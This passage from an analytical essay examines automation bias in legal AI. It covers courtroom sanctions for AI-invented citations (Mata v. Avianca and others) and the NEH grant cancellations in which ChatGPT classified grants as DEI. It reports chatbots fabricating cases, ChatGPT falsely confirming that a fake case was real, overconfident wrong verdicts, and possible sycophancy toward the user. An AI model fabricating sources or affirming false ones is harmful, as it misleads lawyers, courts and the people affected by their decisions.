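Several remedies sound sensible, but the evidence for them is mixed:

- **Explanations.** They had no effect on the police officers' trust. A 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, summarised in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.
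- **Evidence and confidence scores.** In a fact-checking experiment, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that people relied too much on the model's verdict when it came with evidence and reasoning, or with a confidence score. Showing two contrasting verdicts seemed to reduce the problem.
- **Warnings.** In an experiment described in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, a warning made people more likely to verify AI summaries of sources but had no significant effect on how often they verified its answers to maths problems. Some participants said that they trusted AI with maths or had too little time.
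- **Highlighting.** Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students machine help with legal complaints in *Building a Better Lawyer*. Highlighting the relevant text cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries changed neither speed nor quality.

A model can also give a high confidence score to a wrong answer. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three chatbots on 60 Indian contract law cases and asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of at least 9 in 31.7% of the cases, Perplexity in 15.0% and ChatGPT in 6.7%. The prompt told each chatbot to act as a senior judge and give a definite verdict, which may have inflated the scores.

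For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires providers to help users stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this focus on providers for neglecting design and context as causes of the bias. The duty would also seldom protect a compliance reviewer, because software that helps a firm classify its own products would not normally be high-risk.

### Checking a source and checking an application

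Most of the advice to lawyers since courts began penalizing them for invented citations is about checking sources. Whether a category fits a product is a much broader question than whether a case exists, which a lawyer can check in a database in seconds.

Return to the tool that ranks job applicants, and suppose a model classifies it as exempt. The model cites condition (a), on narrow procedural tasks, and recital 53, on detecting duplicates. A reviewer could check this verdict in increasing depth:

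1. **The source exists.** Recital 53 is in the Act, so the verdict passes.
2. **The quotation is accurate.** The recital does mention duplicates, so the verdict passes again.
3. **The source supports the claim.** The recital covers finding duplicates, not ranking people. The reviewer has to read it with the product in mind to notice.
4. **The facts are right and complete.** The model may have seen only a description of the duplicate remover. The reviewer would have to find the sales brochure that advertises the ranking.
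5. **No other rule changes the result.** Ranking applicants very likely counts as profiling, which rules out every exemption. If the model's answer never mentions profiling, the reviewer has to think of it unprompted.

Williams distinguishes errors that appear in the output, such as a misquoted source, from omissions. A reviewer can check errors of the first kind against the record, but can find an omission only by redoing the work. The last two steps mostly concern omissions, so a reviewer who does them carefully loses much of the time the model saved.

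The debt trial fits this account. Worledge and colleagues found that the assistant saved the most time on requirements where people had to search many pages for a specific fact, which they could confirm quickly once the assistant had found it. Checking the chain of ownership took more reasoning, and the gains in speed and accuracy on that requirement were not statistically significant. There were only six defective cases, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

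Good writing can also hide a misapplied law. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, models wrote rulings for a Polish procurement exam. The rulings looked valid at first glance even to the expert jury, which then gave every model zero points for its use of legal provisions. The experts found the errors, but they were marking an exam and had reason to keep looking. *Duty of Competence & Generative AI* (2025) likewise argues that verification takes legal reasoning and judgment as well as a search for hallucinations.

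### From students to compliance staff

Students may be worse than compliance officers at noticing a misapplied rule. Schwarcz, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Like a Lawyer in the Age of Generative AI*, argue that lawyers struggle to evaluate AI answers on complex or unfamiliar issues, and that junior lawyers struggle most. But students in a trial have the advantage of a checklist, a quiet room and no other work. The Los Angeles attorneys had more experience than the students but less than half as much time.

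There is very little experimental evidence on the professionals themselves. Worledge and colleagues mention a 2025 test by Tan and colleagues in which four software lawyers used a model to check dataset licences. The test found large time savings but did not measure the change in accuracy. No published randomised trial seems to have tested compliance staff on classifying their own employer's products.

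An experiment that lasts an afternoon also can't show how months of use affect a reviewer. In the debt trial, about one case in six had a defect in the payment date or time limit, often enough to keep a student alert. A compliance officer might approve a hundred correct verdicts before seeing a wrong one, and may be skimming by then. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that over-reliance or under-reliance could develop over time, and plan a year-long study with the court.

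The participants had no stake in the verdict either. A student gains nothing by finding that a debt is valid, whereas a compliance officer who overturns "exempt" may delay a launch and upset the people who set their salary. The trials leave out that pressure, so they could overstate how often compliance officers would catch false negatives, which tend to benefit the firm.

Experience may teach people to check citations but not other parts of a model's legal work. John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students and asked how often they verified AI citations. Those who had met invented citations several times averaged 4.2 out of 5, and those who had never met one averaged 2.8. The answers are self-reported and do not prove that the encounters caused the checking. If the encounters did cause it, they taught students to check only for invented citations. A reviewer who approves a wrong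 category may never learn of the mistake unless an authority opens the file.

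## Court records of invented citations and the sanctions imposed

Errors in court filings often become public, unlike most errors in compliance files. When a lawyer cites a case that does not exist, a judge may write a ruling about it and impose a sanction, such as a fine, a costs order or a suspension. Courts worldwide have issued about two thousand rulings on such errors. These rulings are good evidence of how professionals come to rely on false statements of law, but not of how often they do.

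### From a ChatGPT prompt to a $5,000 fine

The first widely known case began with an injured knee. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck him on a flight to New York. Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy stops the clock, and they needed cases to support it. The judge, P. Kevin Castel (2023), in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, later set out what they did, using their testimony and the chat log:

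1. Steven Schwartz, who had always practised in state courts, found that his firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a "super search engine".
2. His first prompt told it to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" ("tolled" means paused). ChatGPT produced the argument without citing any cases. Schwartz asked for some, then for more, and ChatGPT made them up.
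3. On 1 March 2023 his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the result, because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. LoDuca read it for style and looked up none of the cases.
4. On 15 March Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven by name. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it, and neither of them withdrew the filing.
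5. The court searched for the cases as well, and in April ordered LoDuca to produce them. On 25 April he filed excerpts, which ChatGPT had written.
6. On 4 May Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he did not deserve a sanction. On 25 May Schwartz admitted where the cases had come from.
7. On 22 June Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports that they also had to write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

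Schwartz did some checking and confirmed two of the cases in his research service. He could not find *Varghese*, a supposed appeals court decision, but told himself that it might be unpublished or hard to access. He also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it answered that it was.

The text of *Varghese* should have alarmed anyone who read it. It begins as a claim over one man's death and then becomes a different man's complaint that an airline refused to let him board. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". A current model would write a much more plausible fake, so reviewers can no longer rely on clues like these.

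Castel gave particular weight to what the lawyers did after Avianca's reply. If they had admitted the truth then, he wrote, the record "would look quite different". He found that they had acted in bad faith by consciously avoiding the truth and making several false statements, including LoDuca's claim to be on vacation, which got them more time.

### The signer's duty to check

The lawyers in Mata's case broke Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which is much older than language models. Under the rule, anyone who files a paper in a US federal court certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. In *Park v. Kim*, a federal appeals court explained that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on and so confirm that they exist.

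In *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal that the Nebraska Supreme Court decided in March 2026, the husband's lawyer denied using AI and blamed the invented citations on a cracked laptop screen and the filing of the wrong draft. The court held that its analysis was the same whether or not the lawyer had used AI. In LoDuca's case, the duty also covered a signer who had done none of the research.

However, the duty to check sources does not require a lawyer to be right about the law. Castel quoted an earlier decision under which "merely incorrect legal statements" do not justify a sanction under Rule 11. A lawyer who reads the correct statute but argues for the wrong category will normally lose the argument but will not be sanctioned. Court records of sanctions therefore contain many invented sources and very few honest misapplications of real ones.

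### Charlotin's database

The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of these decisions. For a decision to be included, the court must have found or implied that a party relied on material invented by generative AI, and must have discussed the matter more than in passing. He makes an exception for some decisions in which a party alleged AI use but the court did not confirm it.

He records four main types of error:

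- **Fabricated:** the source does not exist.
- **False quotes:** the source exists, but the quoted words are not in it.
- **Misrepresented:** the source exists, but does not support the claim.
- **Outdated advice:** the source is no longer good law, for instance because a higher court overturned it.

Most entries are about court cases, but a filing can also misstate exhibits or other evidence. In September 2026, New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

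Of the 50 newest entries in a copy of the database from late January 2026, 47 involved at least one fabricated case, and the other three involved false quotations. Seventeen of the 50 also cited a real source that didn't support the claim, but none had that error alone. Twenty ended with no more than a warning, and only three recorded a sum of money.

Vaquill, a company that sells access to US legal data, found 2,184 cases in the newest version of the database's page, updated on 10 October 2026 (Vaquill, 2026). Of these, 1,492 are from the United States. People representing themselves account for 885 of the US cases, or 59%, and lawyers for 587. The rest mostly involve experts, judges and prosecutors.

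The total has grown about tenfold in fifteen months. The first figure in the table comes from NPR (2025), the second from Charlotin's own page, and the third from the TinyApps blog post *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

| Date | Cases listed | Added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | 206 | |
| About 23 January 2026 | 912 | 3.6 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 4.8 |
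| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The number of cases added per day rose by a third between the first two periods and hardly at all after that. The last column shows how fast Charlotin adds cases, which may include older decisions only just reported to him. Still, these cases no longer seem to be multiplying ever faster, despite the widespread impression that they are.

For US lawyers alone, Vaquill counted 4 entries from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to 12 October. A sum of money appears in 158 of the 587 entries, with a median of $3,000. These sums include opponents' legal fees as well as fines. Charlotin marks 116 of the 587 entries as involving a professional sanction.

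### Which lawyers appear in the records

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford used the database to find out which lawyers were involved. She took the 114 US cases up to 7 October 2025 in which a court or an opponent suspected or showed that a lawyer's filing contained AI errors, and looked up each lawyer's firm and client. Some cases involved more than one firm, so the count of firms is 129.

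| Size of firm | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26 to 100 lawyers | 4 | 3.1% |
| More than 100 lawyers | 7 | 5.4% |
| Government | 2 | 1.6% |

The lawyers represented plaintiffs in 56% of the cases and defendants in 31%. The rest were matters, such as bankruptcy and family disputes, that fit neither label.

Pfefferkorn describes the typical case as a small practice using ChatGPT on behalf of a plaintiff. This is a fair summary of the cases that came to light, but it does not prove that small firms make these mistakes more often, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings come from firms of each size. Small firms may well be more careless, or have no junior lawyer to check citations. They may also use AI more, or handle more of the disputes in which opponents look up every cited case.

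The evidence about which software was used is even thinner. Only 34 of the 114 cases named a tool, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT. In Vaquill's larger, later count, 117 of the 587 US lawyer entries named one. About half of these mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers. A firm that bans ChatGPT but trusts its legal research software would still risk filing invented citations. In *Farris*, an April 2026 case involving Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal technology providers.

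### What courts have imposed

| Case | What was false | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mata v. Avianca, New York, 2023 | Six invented decisions | $5,000 for two lawyers and their firm; letters to the client and judges |
| Ayinde v Haringey, London, 2025 | Five invented cases | £2,000 each for a barrister and a law centre; referrals to regulators |
| Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, Oregon, 2025–26 | 15 invented cases, 8 false quotations | $110,204.38 for two lawyers; claims dismissed |
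| Whiting v. City of Athens, Sixth Circuit, 2026 | More than two dozen fake citations and misstatements | $15,000 for each of two lawyers, plus $26,315.09 in fees |
| Prososki v. Regan, Nebraska, 2026 | 57 errors in 63 citations | Appeal dismissed; lawyer referred for discipline and then suspended |

*Whiting v. City of Athens* arose from a fireworks show in Tennessee. When the appeals court noticed problems in the briefs, it ordered the two lawyers to supply copies of the cases they had cited and explain how they had checked them. They answered that the order was void because a clerk had signed it. Judge John Bush (2026) explained that the federal rule on frivolous appeals allows only costs and legal fees, so the court used its inherent power to impose fines, which required a finding of bad faith. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) points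 out that the court never expressly found that the lawyers had used AI.

*6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore, reports fees of $26,315.09 and a fine of $45,000, apparently by counting $15,000 for each of the three appeals. But the opinion fines each lawyer $15,000 for all three appeals together, so the fines and fees total about $56,000.

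**Couvrette.** This was a family dispute over a winery. The fine followed a price list that the Oregon Court of Appeals (2025) had just introduced, with $500 for each invented citation and $1,000 for each false quotation:

(15 × $500) + (8 × $1,000) = $15,500

According to Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), the judge, Mark Clarke, worried that lawyers would treat a fixed fine as a cost of doing business. He also awarded the opponents $94,704.38 in legal fees, with 85% owed by the lead lawyer and 15% by a local lawyer who had not signed the briefs. The local lawyer had left all the work to the lead lawyer, although the court's rules required him to participate meaningfully. The fine was still unpaid in June 2026, and the plaintiffs have since appealed against later rulings in the case.

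The lead lawyer had tried to repair the briefs by deleting the invented cases, but he left in most of the legal claims they had supported, without any citation. Clarke called this a "coverup". Removing a bad citation from a compliance memo likewise doesn't fix a conclusion that depended on it.

In *Prososki*, a Nebraska lawyer filed an appeal brief with 57 errors in its 63 citations, according to News Channel Nebraska's *Nebraska attorney faces suspension over alleged AI use in state Supreme Court* (2026). Some of the errors were invented cases, and others were made-up quotations attributed to real cases or statutes. The lawyer's client lost the appeal, and the lawyer was suspended in April 2026, a few weeks after the ruling. Vaquill's *Nebraska AI License Suspension* (2026) describes the suspension as temporary and attributes the news to local television.

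In the English case *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a barrister challenging the council's handling of a homeless man's housing cited five cases that did not exist. One judge imposed a costs order, and a senior High Court panel then considered further punishment. The panel found the conduct serious enough to justify contempt proceedings but chose not to start them. It referred the barrister and a solicitor to their regulators and warned that deliberately putting false material before a court could, in the worst cases, be a crime. The same judgment covered a second case, in which a solicitor had relied on his own client's legal research and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. Clarke likewise thought the client in the winery case had probably used AI to draft the briefs.

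The size of the penalty depends heavily on how the lawyer responds. The best comparison is between *Couvrette*, the winery case, and *Doiban*, an Oregon state appeal decided in March 2026. The *Doiban* brief contained at least 15 invented citations and at least nine false quotations, slightly more than in *Couvrette*. The state's penalty schedule set a minimum of $16,500, but the court reduced this to $10,000 because the lawyer had explained the errors in detail, introduced new office procedures, and responded before the schedule existed. The cases also differed in other ways, but the number of errors does not easily explain why the penalty in *Couvrette* was $100,000 larger and the lawsuit was dismissed.

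In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months, mainly because they had repeatedly failed to be candid. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and told her that an honest explanation would probably have earned her a lighter sanction.

### Courts that declined to punish, and judges who made the same mistake

Some courts impose no sanction. In *Gharavi v. Google*, decided in California in January 2026, a lawyer's declaration cited a nonexistent Wisconsin criminal case. According to Charlotin's entry, the lawyer had relied on Bloomberg Law, an established research service. The court found the error inadvertent, not reckless or in bad faith, and refused to impose sanctions. In an Oregon case described in NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), a firm cited two invented cases, promptly admitted it and took remedial steps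 that satisfied the court.

A court may also spare a lawyer who accepts responsibility while sanctioning others on the same case. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a Delaware case with sanctions of $3,000 against two lawyers and none against a third, who had received the filing at the last minute but accepted responsibility for its errors.

Judges have made similar mistakes. In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued an order that temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in education. Wingate replaced it after the state's lawyers pointed out that the order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law. He told Senator Chuck Grassley in a letter that October that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity for a draft, which the court had published before the usual review. Julien Neals,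 a federal judge in New Jersey, also withdrew an opinion in July 2025, after lawyers found false quotations in it and an intern had used ChatGPT in preparing it.

Both judges had staff and a review process, but in each case the parties' lawyers found the errors first. Rule 11 offers no remedy for these errors because it binds lawyers and people who represent themselves, not judges.

Invented citations can also stay in the official record after someone has exposed them, since a judge may have to repeat them to explain what was wrong. Westlaw's copy of *Mundy v. Clickstop, Inc* (2025), from the District Court of Nebraska, has an editor's note warning that some citations in the decision are incorrect or do not exist.

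### Whether sanctions deter

After the Mata story broke in 2023, the programmer Simon Willison expected it to "inoculate" many lawyers against the same mistake, an expectation he later called naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025). Since 2023, the number of cases has grown and the largest US penalty has risen from $5,000 to more than $110,000. In *Whiting*, Bush wrote that the "continuous stream" of new cases showed that smaller fines had "plainly been inadequate".

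The evidence does not support so firm a conclusion. The number of recorded cases depends on several quantities:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with an invented source × share that someone notices × share that a judge writes about

The number of recorded cases could triple even if sanctions worked very well. If sanctions halved the share of AI-assisted filings with an invented source, while the number of such filings tripled and opponents became twice as likely to notice a fake, recorded cases would change by a factor of 3 × ½ × 2, or 3. These figures are hypothetical because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are, but each change is plausible.

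The steadier pace since January 2026 is equally ambiguous. AI use among lawyers has almost certainly continued to grow, so a nearly constant flow of new cases could mean that the error rate is falling, perhaps because of sanctions or because newer models invent fewer citations. It could also mean that judges have tired of writing about a familiar problem.

Evidence about individuals is a little more direct. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers who appeared in more than one case, including one whom courts called out four times within 30 days. That lawyer may have filed all four papers before the first ruling. The *Whiting* lawyers are a clearer example. The two were still working on the appeals that contained the fake citations when a district court suspended one of them for five years in August 2025 for lying to it. But lawyers who defy several courts are probably not typical.

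Modest fines might fail to deter even a lawyer who weighs the costs carefully. Suppose checking every citation takes three hours that the lawyer could otherwise bill at $300 each, so skipping the check saves $900. With a typical penalty of $3,000, the fine alone makes checking worthwhile only if the chance of paying it is above 30% ($900 ÷ $3,000). Most lawyers also care about their reputation and their clients, so the real deterrent is stronger than the fine. Charlotin told AFP that a lawyer's credibility is "in tatters" after such an episode.

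The calculation also assumes that the lawyer knows the risk. Schwartz testified that he had not imagined that ChatGPT could invent a case, and a penalty cannot deter someone from taking a risk they have never considered. Publicity may have done more than the fines to make lawyers aware of it. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a ruling in which the judge wrote that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse", fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered three hours of training. People representing themselves, who make up most of the US entries, probably read fewer of these warnings and have no law licence to lose.

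Because court filings are public, researchers could test deterrence properly by drawing a random sample of filings from each month, looking up every citation, and comparing the error rate before and after a well-publicised sanction. Filings from before ChatGPT's release would show how many bad citations lawyers produced without it. Software could do much of the checking. Charlotin's reference checker, PelAIkan, found at least two invented citations in a brief from a Kansas case where the court had not established whether there were any. No one seems to have published such a study yet.

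### Why these errors come to light

In all four American cases in the table above, an opponent raised the problem early. Avianca's lawyers listed the missing decisions, and the City of Athens mentioned suspicious citations in a footnote. The defendants in the winery case suggested that AI had "perhaps hallucinated" two cases, and the wife in the Nebraska divorce gave the court a chart of false citations.

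Opponents have good reasons to check citations, since they receive every filing, can gain an advantage by discrediting it, and may have their time paid for by the other side. In October 2026 a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his fake citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. When the opponent is also representing themselves, or never responds to the lawsuit, only the court is likely to check.

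Proving that a case was invented is also unusually easy, because it doesn't require an opinion about the law involved. A US citation gives the volume and page of a published series, so anyone can check whether the case is there. For *Varghese*, Castel found an unrelated decision at the cited page and another unrelated case under the docket number. The clerk of the appeals court confirmed that the court had no such decision.

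Misapplied law is much harder to establish. Lawyers disagree in good faith about what a real case means, and a judge who thinks one of them is wrong rules for the other side. The ruling need not mention AI, and nobody may know that a model wrote the argument. We can therefore infer little from the scarcity of such cases in Charlotin's database about how often models misapply the law. They still do so regularly in the tests described earlier.

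A filing can contain invented citations and still reach the right conclusion. Charlotin told AFP that lawyers sometimes win despite the hallucinations because they were right on the merits. In *Whiting*, one of the real decisions the lawyers cited did support the rule they cited it for, although they gave the wrong citation and misdescribed another part of the decision.

The number of invented citations is a poor measure of wrong legal conclusions, even in court. It is a worse measure for a firm's private classification files, because no opponent reads them as one would read a court filing.

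## Documented uses by a government and by firms

Outsiders rarely see how an organisation used a language model to assign something to a legal category. The fullest record so far comes from a lawsuit against the US government. In April 2025, officials cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds work in history, literature and similar subjects. They had used ChatGPT to help decide which grants involved "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) reconstructed what they did from emails, spreadsheets and testimony.

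ChatGPT's role in the cancellations almost went undisclosed. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI, and produced about 3,700 more only after McMahon ordered it to. The cancellation letters cited the President's agenda and mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, whose name appeared at the bottom of the letters, testified that he had not known ChatGPT was used.

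### From an executive order to one question

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end DEI grants as far as the law allowed, and to list the grantees that had received money "to provide or advance" DEI programmes, services or activities. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) reviewed the awards made since January 2021, when President Biden took office. They rated each one high, medium or low for its connection to DEI, environmental justice or "gender ideology", or N/A if they saw no connection.

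On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House office set up that January to cut spending, met the agency's leaders. Both men were in their twenties and had no government experience. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

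They received the staff's spreadsheet the next day. According to the American Historical Association's *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), a filing by the side that won, Fox labelled as DEI every grant the staff had flagged, whatever its rating. He then sent ChatGPT the description of each of the 1,162 grants that the staff had rated N/A, using the same prompt each time: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The reply had to be under 120 characters, begin with "Yes." or "No.", include a brief explanation, and avoid the phrases "this initiative" and "this description". A combined spreadsheet was ready by 17 March.

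The problems began before ChatGPT produced any output, because Fox had changed the rule. The order covered money given to provide or advance DEI programmes, but he asked whether a project related to DEI at all, which could include almost any history book about a minority. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT would interpret the term. ChatGPT's only information about each project was the short description in the spreadsheet. Neither man opened a grant application or a project's website, although Cavanaugh testified that he considered the descriptions thorough. The 120-character limit, about twenty words, also left ChatGPT little room to give reasons.

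The prompt also left out a rule from the statute that created the NEH, in which Congress told the agency to support work reflecting the culture of minority and tribal communities, among others. A project of exactly the kind Congress had asked for was therefore likely to get a "Yes."

### What ChatGPT answered

The table lists six grants that ChatGPT classified as DEI. The first comes from the American Historical Association's *Exhibit 21* (2026), part of the released evidence, and the other five come from McMahon's opinion.

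| Project | From ChatGPT's explanation |
|---|---|
| Cleaning and rehousing about 1,500 museum objects after a flood in Roswell | "the support of a collections intern" |
| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | the industry "influenced municipal government officials to favor plastics" |
| Restoring Albany's oldest surviving building from the Dutch colonial period | "preserving and celebrating the historic architecture and culture" |
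| An edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" |
| Digitising recordings of Boston Pops concerts | "sharing valuable cultural heritage" |
| A documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people during Reconstruction | an event that "significantly impacted Black civil rights" |

How many of these six answers are false positives depends on the definition of DEI, which nobody had settled. Fox testified that he took it to cover anything focused on a particular ethnicity, culture or gender. By that definition, the Colfax answer is correct, and the Albany answer arguably is too, because a focus on the Dutch is a focus on a particular culture. By the wording of the executive order, a documentary about a massacre does not obviously provide or advance a DEI programme. The answer about the intern in Roswell is wrong under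 any definition.

The plastics answer also broke two of the prompt's instructions, unless an earlier version of the prompt produced it. It was well over 120 characters and used the words "this description". Fox could have spotted that kind of failure without knowing anything about plastics.

Two grants about veterans come closer to a controlled comparison. One paid for discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences, from the Second World War to Afghanistan. The other brought veterans, serving soldiers and people in West Texas together to read war literature. ChatGPT answered "Yes" to the first, explaining that the grant recognised Chinese American veterans, and "No" to the second, explaining that it "focuses on veterans". McMahon concluded that the difference was race. The two descriptions also differ in other ways, so the pair is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes a single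 word, but ChatGPT's explanations support her reading.

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. Such sycophancy is possible, but the wording of the question seems enough to explain the answers. The question contained an undefined term and the words "at all", so a literal-minded reader could find some link to inclusion in a great many museum projects. ChatGPT also answered no for several hundred grants, which does not look like simple eagerness to please.

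### Staff ratings, ChatGPT's answers and the figure of 97%

Since Fox gave ChatGPT only the N/A grants, every "Yes" contradicted the agency's own staff. How often this happened is less certain than the press coverage suggests. Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT flagged 1,057 of 1,163 proposals, which would be 91%. (The extra proposal is probably the spreadsheet's header row.) But according to the American Historical Association, the 1,057 grants marked as DEI include those that the staff had flagged themselves, which Fox did not give to ChatGPT.

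A rough estimate is possible from other totals. The plaintiffs' filing puts the number of grants that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged at about 400. If all of them were among the 1,162, ChatGPT said yes to the other 760 or so, about 66%. McMahon's totals give a slightly lower figure. She counts about 1,477 grants on the lists to cancel and about 40 that survived:

unflagged grants = 1,477 + 40 − 1,057 = 460

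"Yes" answers = 1,162 − 460 = 702, or about 60%

| Staff rating | ChatGPT: yes | ChatGPT: no |
|---|---|---|
| N/A (1,162 grants) | About 700–760 | About 400–460 |
| Low, medium or high | Not asked | Not asked |

Both estimates assume that the lists cover the same grants, which may not be quite true. The American Council of Learned Societies (2026), another plaintiff, has published an index of the evidence, including the spreadsheet of ChatGPT's answers, so an exact count should be possible.

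Accounts of the case also disagree about a figure of 97%. It does not appear in the opinion, but it follows from McMahon's totals, which show that DOGE cancelled 1,477 of these 1,517 Biden-era grants. The figure is neither the share of grants that ChatGPT called DEI nor ChatGPT's error rate.

The 60% to 66% is also not an error rate, because the staff's ratings are a poor standard for judging ChatGPT's answers. The staff were rating how far a grant promoted DEI, which is a narrower question than Fox's, and they did not always keep to it. They rated a book about Black and Indigenous farmers "high" partly because it "discusses racial discrimination", although discussing a subject is not the same as promoting a programme. The table also lacks a row for the grants that the staff had flagged. Nobody asked ChatGPT about those, so the record does not show how many it would have missed.

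The examples in the opinion can't be used to estimate error rates, because the plaintiffs and the judge picked them for being striking. A set of 1,162 answers could contain twenty absurd ones whether or not the rest were sensible. A researcher could draw a random sample from the spreadsheet, including the "No" answers, and have several lawyers apply the order's wording without seeing ChatGPT's answers. That would give error rates and show how often the lawyers agreed with each other. I expect agreement would be low because the category is so vague.

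### A "No" rarely saved a grant

Most grants were cancelled whichever answer ChatGPT gave. Cavanaugh testified that no grant related to DEI could go on the list to keep, so a "Yes" meant cancellation. Fox and Cavanaugh also went through the unflagged grants and presumed them "wasteful" unless they fitted the new administration's priorities. Only about 40 of the unflagged grants were kept, so roughly nine in ten grants that received a "No" were cancelled too.

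If ChatGPT had said no to every grant it saw, and the extra grants marked no had survived at the same rate, between 60 and 75 more might have survived. Their loss is real to the people concerned, but they are a small part of the 1,477, so a better model would have improved the paperwork much more than the result.

One person in the process, McDonald, did notice mistakes, but Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that where the stated rationale showed no DEI component, there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding", though he conceded in the same email that the decision was Fox and Cavanaugh's. When shown an explanation about digitising old anatomical flap books during his testimony, he said that it mischaracterised the grant. His case differs from most of the experiments on reviewers, which concern people who fail to notice a wrong answer.

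Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step" and could have changed the outcome, but McMahon found no example of him disagreeing with an answer and sparing the grant. Fox copied the explanations word for word into the lists.

### Who made the classification

By McMahon's summary, the government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. In the milder passage she quotes from its brief, the government described Fox as using ChatGPT only to bring out context and inform the rationale. She rejected the argument in either form, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. She held that once the government adopts a model's classifications in its official actions, they are the government's own for constitutional purposes.

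McMahon compared the argument to a lawyer blaming ChatGPT for invented citations despite the duty to check them. Fox had also made the argument hard to sustain by defending individual answers when lawyers asked him about them. He agreed that the Colfax documentary was DEI because it focused on "a singular race".

The explanations that Fox requested became some of the best evidence against him. McMahon wrote that in hundreds of cases they made clear that ChatGPT had answered yes solely because a project involved a particular race, sex or other protected trait. This overstates what the explanations show about how the model reached its answers, since the experiments on rule sensitivity found that a model's stated basis often does not determine its verdict. The overstatement hardly affects the legal result, because DOGE put the explanations in a column headed "DEI Rationale" and acted on them,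 which made them DOGE's reasons whether or not they had determined ChatGPT's answers.

A firm that keeps a model's explanation in its compliance file should expect the same treatment, because the explanation shows what the firm was willing to rely on.

### What the court decided, and what it left open

McMahon declared the cancellations unlawful on three grounds:

- They violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, by withdrawing money because of the views that projects seemed to express and because of their association with the previous administration.
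- They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by using race, religion, sex and similar traits as criteria.
- DOGE had no power to make them, because Congress had given authority over the grants to the NEH's chair.

None of these depends on ChatGPT having been inaccurate. McMahon discusses whaling museums and fine metalwork at length, but she also writes that "it did not matter whether the characterization was correct". The government would have lost even if a perfect classifier or careful clerks had applied the same criteria.

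The plaintiffs also argued that the process was "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets US courts review whether agencies have good reasons for what they do. This claim was the best suited to testing the method, but McMahon did not decide it, because recent Supreme Court orders had left it unclear whether her court could hear such claims about grants, and the plaintiffs had already won. The ruling is therefore good authority that an agency is responsible for the classifications it adopts, but it does not establish how reliable a model has to be or how much checking an agency owes the people it classifies.

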